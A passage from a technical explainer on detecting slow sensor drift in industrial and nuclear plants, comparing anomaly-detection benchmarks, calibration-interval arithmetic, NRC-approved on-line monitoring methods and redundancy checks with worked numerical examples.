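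"Gradual" means something different in these experiments than it does for an ageing sensor. The plant takes 10 to 60 minutes to respond to a change. Operators overheated the column's boiler by slowly raising the temperature of the heating oil 10 °C, and imitated a blocked pipe by partly closing a valve. They produced faulty level readings by loosening the pipes to the instrument or changing the settings of its adapter.

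None of the listed faults is a slow sensor drift. Muraleedharan and colleagues calibrated the sensors and corrected any drift they noticed, which removes this fault from the data. The runs were also too short for much drift to build up. Most of the butanol and OME runs lasted about 10 hours, in which thermometer A would drift by 0.008 °C. Even over all 520 hours of water data, its error would reach only 0.43 °C.

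Normal operation included slow changes. The feed pump had no automatic flow control, so the feed rate drifted, and so did the flow out of the bottom of the column. A detector that flagged any slow trend would have raised false alarms on these healthy measurements.

### Real plant data in NoBOOM

The distillation data belong to a larger collection that Wagner, Hartung and colleagues presented in *NoBOOM* (2025) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They describe it as the first collection of datasets for detecting anomalies in real chemical processes. Besides the pilot-plant data, it contains experiments from a laboratory plant and labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

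The BASF data come closest to ordinary industrial operation, but the company could not share every detail of the process. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues note in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) that these data have far fewer annotations than the university datasets. A researcher who doesn't know what each sensor measures and what the operators did would find it hard to tell a drifting instrument from a real change in the process.

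The laboratory plant does have sensor faults. For *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) ran 119 experiments of one to eight hours and recorded 18 sensors every second. In some experiments, they deliberately corrupted temperature or pressure readings, for instance with noise or drift. These corrupted readings are the closest match in the collection to A's fault.

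But these disturbances usually lasted between 2 and 20 minutes. Thermometer A drifts by 0.0003 °C in 20 minutes, while the best thermometers in the laboratory plant are accurate to 0.1 °C. An artificial drift has to be hundreds of times faster than A's to be visible within 20 minutes. A detector that catches such a fast drift might still miss one that takes months.

The labels help measure detection delay because they separate the time before a disturbance becomes visible, which Arweiler and colleagues call the blind phase, from the time after. An experienced operator decided afterwards, from the recorded data, when the blind phase had ended. A delay measured from that moment leaves out the blind phase, which for a slowly drifting sensor could be most of the time that matters.

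Arweiler and colleagues also tried detectors that had performed excellently on the Tennessee Eastman data, but the preliminary results were very poor. Werner and colleagues later built a simulation of the laboratory plant to supply more data. It covers 115 of the experiments and 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies, but it cannot reproduce sensor noise or drift. For experiments with those faults, it simulates only the undisturbed periods.

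### Sensor drift in a sodium loop

One recent comparison does include drifting sensors on real equipment. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels of data. Blakely fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day with one decision every 30 seconds, and measured the share of drifting samples that each detector flagged.

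| Best detector of each kind | Drift samples flagged on the simulator | Drift samples flagged on the sodium loop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, such as PCA and T² | 100% | 100% |
| Neural: an autoencoder and a prediction network | 100% | 10% |

The simulator result alone gives no reason to prefer classical or deep detectors. On the sodium loop, the classical detectors did far better at an alarm rate that operators might accept.

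However, a detector that flags 10% of samples during drift may catch more than 10% of faults, because each fault spans many samples. An hour of drift has 120 samples, so a detector that scores every sample would raise about 12 alarms, compared with 0.12 on average in a normal hour. An operator might well notice the difference, unless all the alarms came late in the drift.

The artificial drift also included dropouts, when the reading briefly stopped updating. A reading that freezes and then jumps is easier to detect than one that only creeps upwards. Every sample of this combined fault was detected, but the results do not show how many would have been detected from drift alone.

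The test periods also lay inside the training period, so each detector had already trained on the healthy version of the readings that Blakely altered for the test. In a working plant, a detector runs on data from new months, with different weather and ageing equipment, so its false-positive rate could be much higher than 0.1%. Neural networks can fit their training data very closely, so their scores on the healthy readings may have been unusually low. That would help them in this test, so the overlap probably does not explain why they did worse.

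A lack of tuning is a more likely explanation. Blakely never varied the neural networks' settings, and better ones might have raised the 10% considerably.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

In the 2026 pilot-plant benchmark, the best deep method had a higher F1 score than the best classical one on all three datasets, with an average of 0.624 compared with 0.562. In Blakely's test on the sodium loop, the best classical detector outperformed the deep ones by a wide margin.

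In both studies, the winning type of detector had an advantage because more methods of that type were tested. Hartung and colleagues compared the best of 26 deep methods with the best of four classical ones, while Blakely compared the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural ones. If all methods were equally good and only chance separated them, a deep method would score highest 87% of the time in the first study and a classical one 67% of the time in the second. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the small difference in F1 than for the gap between 100% and 10%.

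The amount of tuning also differed. Hartung and colleagues spent up to 24 hours of computing time tuning each method. This probably helps neural networks more than PCA, because networks have more settings.

The alarm thresholds may matter even more. The best F1 score in the pilot-plant benchmark was 0.718, on the OME data, where 36% of the test samples were anomalous. If precision and recall were equal and each sample counted separately, that detector would raise an alarm on about 16% of normal samples. With a decision every 30 seconds, it would raise roughly 460 false alarms in a day of normal operation. The best classical detector on the same data scored 0.666, which would mean about 540 false alarms under the same assumptions.

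No control room could use either detector at those settings. The benchmark therefore ranks methods by how well they separate normal and anomalous samples at very high alarm rates, and the order could be different at 0.1%. Blakely's figures are for alarm rates that operators would use, but they cover fewer detectors and only artificial faults.

The type of fault also differs. Blocked pipes and overheating affect temperatures, pressures and flows together, often through nonlinear relations that PCA describes badly. A deep network can learn such relations, which could explain its advantage on the distillation data. A drifting sensor breaks the relation between its own reading and the others, at first without affecting the process.

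For thermometers A and B, that relation is a straight line, and PCA can estimate it almost exactly from 400 healthy days. An autoencoder would have to learn the same line through a more complicated model, and any extra error it makes in rebuilding normal readings raises its alarm limit. If its typical rebuilding error were 1 °C, it would miss a drift of 0.73 °C, which is enough to bring PCA's average residual to PCA's alarm limit.

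## What does catch slow drift in time?

Engineers catch slow drift in time by comparing the sensor with something that doesn't share its error, such as a reference standard, another instrument or a physical balance. The alarm has to come early enough for them to respond before the error exceeds what the process tolerates.

### The tolerance test

For a steady drift, the deadline for a useful alarm is

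latest useful alarm = tolerance / drift rate − response time

Suppose the process in the two-thermometer example tolerates an error of 0.5 °C. Thermometer A drifts by 0.02 °C a day, so it reaches that error on day 25. If a technician needs five days to confirm the fault and recalibrate A, the alarm must come by day 20.

| Detector | Drift reaches the alarm limit | Error in A | Compared with day 25 |
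|---|---|---|---|
| 99% limit on A alone | day 259 | 5.2 °C | 234 days late |
| SPE on A and B | day 36 | 0.73 °C | 11 days late |
| CUSUM on A − B | day 19 | 0.38 °C | 6 days early |

The figures in the table leave out noise and depend on the drift being steady, B staying accurate and the reference period being free of faults. The figure for A alone also depends on no controller acting on A's reading. The three detectors also have different false alarm rates. With noise included and all three set to one false alarm every 465 days, the first alarm comes on average on about days 96, 25 and 17. Only the CUSUM then leaves time to respond, and by a rough calculation its alarm would still come after day 20 in about one case in five.

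Slower drift is easier to catch in time, even though the alarm takes longer. At 0.002 °C a day, an EWMA chart on A − B takes about 67 days on average to raise an alarm, but A then reads only 0.13 °C high and won't reach the 0.5 °C tolerance until day 250. At 0.2 °C a day, the chart takes about four days, and the error passes the tolerance on the third day. At roughly 0.06 °C a day, the alarm comes, on average, just as the error reaches the tolerance, which leaves no time for a repair.

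### How often to check against a reference

The most direct check compares the sensor with a known value. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, describes how nuclear plants usually do this. Technicians isolate the instrument, sometimes by removing it, and apply a series of known inputs. For a chemical sensor, a laboratory can instead analyse a sample from the process.

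If technicians recalibrate the sensor at every check, the longest safe interval is

interval = (tolerance − reference error) / drift rate − response time

The response time here runs from the measurement to the correction. With a reference accurate to 0.1 °C and a response time of five days, A needs a check every (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.02 − 5 = 15 days. The same rule gives very different intervals for the instruments described at the start:

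| Instrument | Drift | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Good platinum thermometer in ordinary use | 0.005 °C a year | about 80 years |
| Platinum thermometer that drifts 0.2 °C in 18 months at 320 °C | 0.13 °C a year | about 3 years |
| Thermometer A | 0.02 °C a day | 15 days |
| Type N thermocouple at 1,200 °C | 0.13 °C a day | none |

The thermocouple uses up its allowance in three days, before anyone can respond, so the plant must respond faster, accept a wider tolerance or continuously compare the thermocouple with another instrument. The 80-year figure only means that ordinary drift doesn't limit the interval. Moisture or a damaged wire could ruin the thermometer much sooner. The three-year figure is also optimistic, because 37% of the thermometers in that test drifted further or failed. The formula should therefore use the fastest reasonably likely drift rate, taken from calibration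 records. A plant without records should start with short intervals.

Many technicians adjust an instrument only if its error exceeds some limit. That limit must also be subtracted from the tolerance, because a sensor with an error just below the limit keeps that error until the next check. If technicians don't correct errors below 0.2 °C, the interval between checks for A falls from 15 days to 5.

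Laboratory error and delay both shorten the allowable interval between samples. Suppose an ammonia sensor drifts by 0.02 mg/L a day and the plant can tolerate an error of 0.5 mg/L. If the laboratory is accurate to 0.3 mg/L and the correction comes three days after sampling, the plant needs a sample every week. If the laboratory is accurate to 0.1 mg/L and the correction comes the same day, it needs one every 20 days. The operator also has to compare the result with the sensor's reading at the time of sampling, since the process may have changed before the result arrives.

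### Redundant sensors in nuclear plants

The longest-running alternative to frequent reference checks comes from nuclear power. US plants check their pressure transmitters by hand at the end of every fuel cycle, usually every 18 to 24 months, according to AMS (Analysis and Measurement Services), a company that sells a replacement for this routine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* cites studies in which fewer than 5% of instruments needed correction. It puts the cost of each calibration at $900 to $2,000.

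On-line calibration monitoring compares sensors while the plant is running, so that technicians need to calibrate only those that appear to have drifted. The simplest version works on groups of transmitters that measure the same quantity. As AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) describes, software averages the group's readings, subtracts that average from each reading, and then averages each transmitter's deviations by month. An analyst compares these monthly deviations with a limit. Data from startup and shutdown show whether a transmitter is accurate at other points in its range.

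### Estimating a sensor with kernel regression

Some sensors have no duplicates, so engineers estimate their readings from related instruments. A common method is auto-associative kernel regression, which Ahmed, in *Fault Detection*, describes step by step. The software stores many sets of readings from normal operation. When a new set x arrives, it measures the distance dₖ from x to each stored set xₖ and calculates a weighted average:

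estimate = Σ wₖxₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(−dₖ² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. At a distance of 3h, a stored set has about 1% of the maximum weight, so the estimate depends mostly on past days that resembled today.

Suppose A reads 71 °C, which is 1 °C too high, and B correctly reads 70 °C. With plenty of healthy data and a bandwidth of 0.5 °C, the estimates are about 70.55 °C for A and 70.42 °C for B, so the residuals are about +0.45 °C and −0.42 °C. With ten similar thermometers, A's residual would grow to about 0.78 °C and the others' would shrink to about −0.09 °C.

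Kernel regression does not assume that the sensors are linearly related, but it can only reproduce conditions similar to those in its stored data. If the tank moves to 80 °C and the stored readings end at 76 °C, both thermometers will show residuals of about 4 °C even though both are accurate. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008) devotes case studies to this problem and to training on faulty data.

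The method also has to compare each new set with every stored one, so engineers often keep only a representative selection. In Ahmed's example, recording 48 signals from a reactor coolant pump every 30 seconds for a year produces about a million sets.

By 2005, several US plants were trying kernel methods. At Palo Verde in Arizona, a commercial version detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed pump seal, according to the NRC review. These cases show that the method can find real faults, but not how early it finds slow drift.

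### The sequential probability ratio test

Engineers still need a rule for deciding when a residual is too large. The sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations: the residual r averages zero, or it averages some chosen offset μ. After each reading, the software updates a running total of the evidence:

new total = old total + (μ / σ²) × (r − μ/2)

where σ² is the residual's normal variance. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α), and declares the sensor normal when it falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and β that of a miss, for each decision rather than each reading. After declaring the sensor normal, the software starts again from zero.

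Ahmed gives an example with μ = 0.46, σ² = 0.12 and both error probabilities at 1%, which puts the two thresholds at +4.6 and −4.6. Each reading adds 3.8 × (r − 0.23) to the total. With an offset of 0.46, the total rises by 0.88 per reading on average and reaches the alarm threshold in five or six readings. With an offset of 0.11, the total tends to fall towards the "normal" threshold instead. The test therefore tends to accept as normal any error smaller than half the chosen offset.

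With slow drift, early readings therefore count as evidence against a fault. For A − B without noise, with μ set to the tolerance of 0.5 °C and the same thresholds, the test classifies the sensors as normal on day 4. The total then falls to −4.0 by day 12 and doesn't return to zero until day 20. The test raises an alarm on day 24, one day before the error reaches the tolerance. A CUSUM with the same increments and alarm threshold would raise one on day 21, because its total can't fall below zero.

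### What the US regulator accepted

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, asked the NRC to let plants calibrate sensors less often if they used on-line monitoring. Under its proposal, a safety-related sensor could go up to eight years without manual calibration, but technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle.

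The NRC accepted the general concept on 24 July 2000 with 14 requirements, but did not endorse any algorithm. Plants had to show that their method could distinguish process changes from instrument drift, and they had to include the method's own uncertainty in the alarm limits. They also had to exclude sensors that normally operate at one end of their range, unless they could justify including them.

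The 2006 NRC review applies a form of the tolerance test to these limits. If a plant analyses its data every three months in an 18-month fuel cycle, a sensor can drift for three more months before the next analysis. The review therefore reduces the drift allowance to 15/18 of its full value.

Plants made little use of the approval. Shumaker explains in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive.

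AMS later submitted a narrower method, which the NRC approved in an evaluation dated 11 August 2021. AMS's filing requires simple averaging and parity space, another way of combining redundant readings. Empirical models, such as kernel regression, need separate approval. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* limits the method to pressure, level and flow transmitters, so a plant would need a further review to use it for thermometers such as A.

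The draft also sets five conditions for each plant. The plant must propose changes to its operating rules, trace where calibration errors arise, and justify its limit for flagging drift. It must also set a maximum interval between manual calibrations within each group and reconsider any earlier decision to stop testing how fast its transmitters respond.

AMS says Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia were the first US reactors to use the approved method. The company also reports approvals for six reactor units and requests for 11 more.

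### How well the monitoring worked

The best evidence comes from Sizewell B in England, where technicians kept calibrating by hand while the monitoring ran. In figures cited by the NRC draft, the two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the monitoring flagged a transmitter that didn't need adjustment, and in 0.5%, it missed a transmitter that needed it.

Agreement with manual calibration is a poor measure of a monitor's performance when few transmitters drift. The draft cites an estimate that about 10% of transmitters need adjustment after a fuel cycle, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would agree with manual calibration about 90% of the time. The share of faulty transmitters that the monitor catches is more informative. At Sizewell, the monitoring missed faults in 0.5% of all transmitters. If 10% were faulty, it caught about 95% of the faulty ones; if 5% were faulty,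 it caught about 90%.

A later count by AMS, covering 2005 to 2020, is less favourable. Of 921 transmitters, the monitoring passed 11 that manual calibration then found to be faulty. The same calculation gives a detection rate of 88% or 76%. AMS compares the 11 missed transmitters, about 1% of the total, with the roughly 5% that technicians miscalibrate by hand during an outage, but the two percentages measure different kinds of error.

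The counts also conflict. AMS quotes an EPRI report with 12 missed transmitters in fuel cycles 5 to 7 alone, more than the 11 it gives for cycles 5 to 15. Reclassified cases may explain the difference, since EPRI found explanations for 11 of the 12.

All 12 transmitters read too high. If drift were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all 12 erring the same way would be about 1 in 2,000. EPRI suggests that the calibration equipment may have been slightly off. Upward drift across whole groups could produce the same pattern, although the NRC draft reports no sign of that.

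### When redundant sensors drift together

Averaging cannot reveal an error that all the sensors in a group share. The case for using it in nuclear plants therefore depends on evidence that their transmitters drift independently. EPRI studied 1,139 instruments at 18 US plants, using records from 1975 to 1996. The instruments were as likely to drift up as down, and redundant transmitters did not tend to drift together. A later study of more than 20,000 calibration records from 41 reactor units found that most transmitters showed no time-dependent drift.

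Redundancy that works for these transmitters may fail for chemical sensors because they can drift in the same direction, as Ohmura and colleagues found with commercial pH sensors.

As a precaution, the approved method requires a "backstop", the longest time that a group may run before technicians calibrate at least one of its transmitters. AMS calculates it from past calibrations. In one group of three, technicians had adjusted the transmitters in 6, 5 and 4 of 12 checks, at average intervals of 18 months. Multiplying the three proportions gives a 6.9% chance that all three need adjustment at once. The chance that three independent drifts have the same direction is one in four, so the chance of a common drift is 1.7%. The backstop for a maximum chance of 5% is then

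18 months × (5% / 1.7%)² ≈ 150 months

or about 12 years. For some steam generator level transmitters, which technicians adjusted at nearly every check, the backstop was only about 18 months.

This calculation has a serious weakness because it multiplies the probabilities as if the transmitters drifted independently, while a shared cause is dangerous because it makes them drift together. Given the same records, the chance that all three need adjustment at once could be as high as 33%. If they also drifted in the same direction, the backstop would fall to its minimum of 18 months. The result also depends on the square in the formula, which comes from assuming that the probability grows with the square root of time. If it grew in proportion to time, the backstop would be 52 months instead of 150.

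A more cautious alternative is to use the rule for reference checks. Monitoring the difference between sensors A and B reveals drift that they don't share, so reference checks only have to catch shared drift. If that could reach 0.002 °C a day, technicians would need to check one of the sensors every 195 days.

### Heat and mass balances

A heat balance provides a comparison even when all the thermometers are the same type. In the cooled tank from the section on fault isolation, the flow, the incoming water's temperature and the heat removed give an estimate of the tank's temperature without using A. If random errors in the flow and the heat are each 1%, the estimate has an error of about 0.28 °C. An EWMA chart of A minus this estimate would then alarm after about 18 days on average, only two days later than the chart of A − B.

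That result depends on the other instruments not drifting. A flow meter that drifted by 0.1% a day would shift the estimate by 0.02 °C a day, as fast as A drifts. Heat loss through the walls would also have to stay constant or be included in the calculation.

Data reconciliation applies the same idea to a whole plant. It adjusts all the readings as little as possible so that every balance holds, allowing larger changes to readings from less accurate instruments. Suppose the meter on a pipe entering a junction reads 100 units of water, and the meters on the two branches leaving it read 60 and 43. If all three meters are equally accurate, the smallest adjustment gives 101, 59 and 42. Each reading changes by one unit, so this mismatch alone can't identify the faulty meter. More balances that share some of these meters can narrow down which one is faulty.

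The 2006 NRC review reported that no plant was known to use data reconciliation to monitor sensor calibration, although developers in Europe had proposed it. The method's performance on slow drift in working plants therefore remains largely unmeasured.

### Small test moves

Operators can also change the process slightly and see whether the sensor responds. The IEEE standard that the NRC draft quotes gives this and feeding the sensor a substitute input as examples of ways to check a safety sensor during operation.

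A test move is a good way to expose a stuck sensor. If operators warm the tank by 0.3 °C and A's reading stays the same, A isn't following the tank. A single reading before and after the move would be too noisy to show this, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.28 °C. Averaging 16 readings on each side reduces that to 0.07 °C, if the tank is otherwise steady and the noise is independent.

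If A has drifted by a constant offset, its reading still rises by 0.3 °C when the tank does, so the change doesn't reveal the error. The test can reveal a wrong gain, but a 5% gain error changes the response by only 0.015 °C, far too little to detect this way. Finding an offset requires a substitute input with a known value, which makes the test a reference check.

Test moves also use up some of the tolerance. If A already reads 0.3 °C high and the controller has let the tank cool by that amount, lowering the temperature by another 0.3 °C would take it outside the 0.5 °C limit. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly count the resources used, the risk and any change to the sample as drawbacks of a diagnostic action in an automated laboratory.

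Natural fluctuations can sometimes replace a deliberate move. AMS samples transmitters up to 2,000 times a second and analyses how quickly they follow small variations in pressure or flow. At two nuclear plants, blocked sensing lines had slowed the response to more than 10 seconds. After workers cleared the lines, the response took less than half a second. This analysis finds sensors that respond slowly, but detecting slow drift still requires comparing levels.

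### What input detectors are still useful for

OOD detectors remain useful for abrupt faults. If A jumps from 70 to 85 °C, a distance score flags the first wrong reading, while a monthly average might take weeks to show the problem. The detectors also catch impossible combinations, such as a sudden gap of 2 °C between A and B, even if each reading is normal on its own.

An OOD detector can also warn that a plant has entered a new operating regime, for which the learned controller has no training data. Until engineers have collected healthy readings under the new conditions, they can rely on reference checks instead of the residuals from kernel regression.
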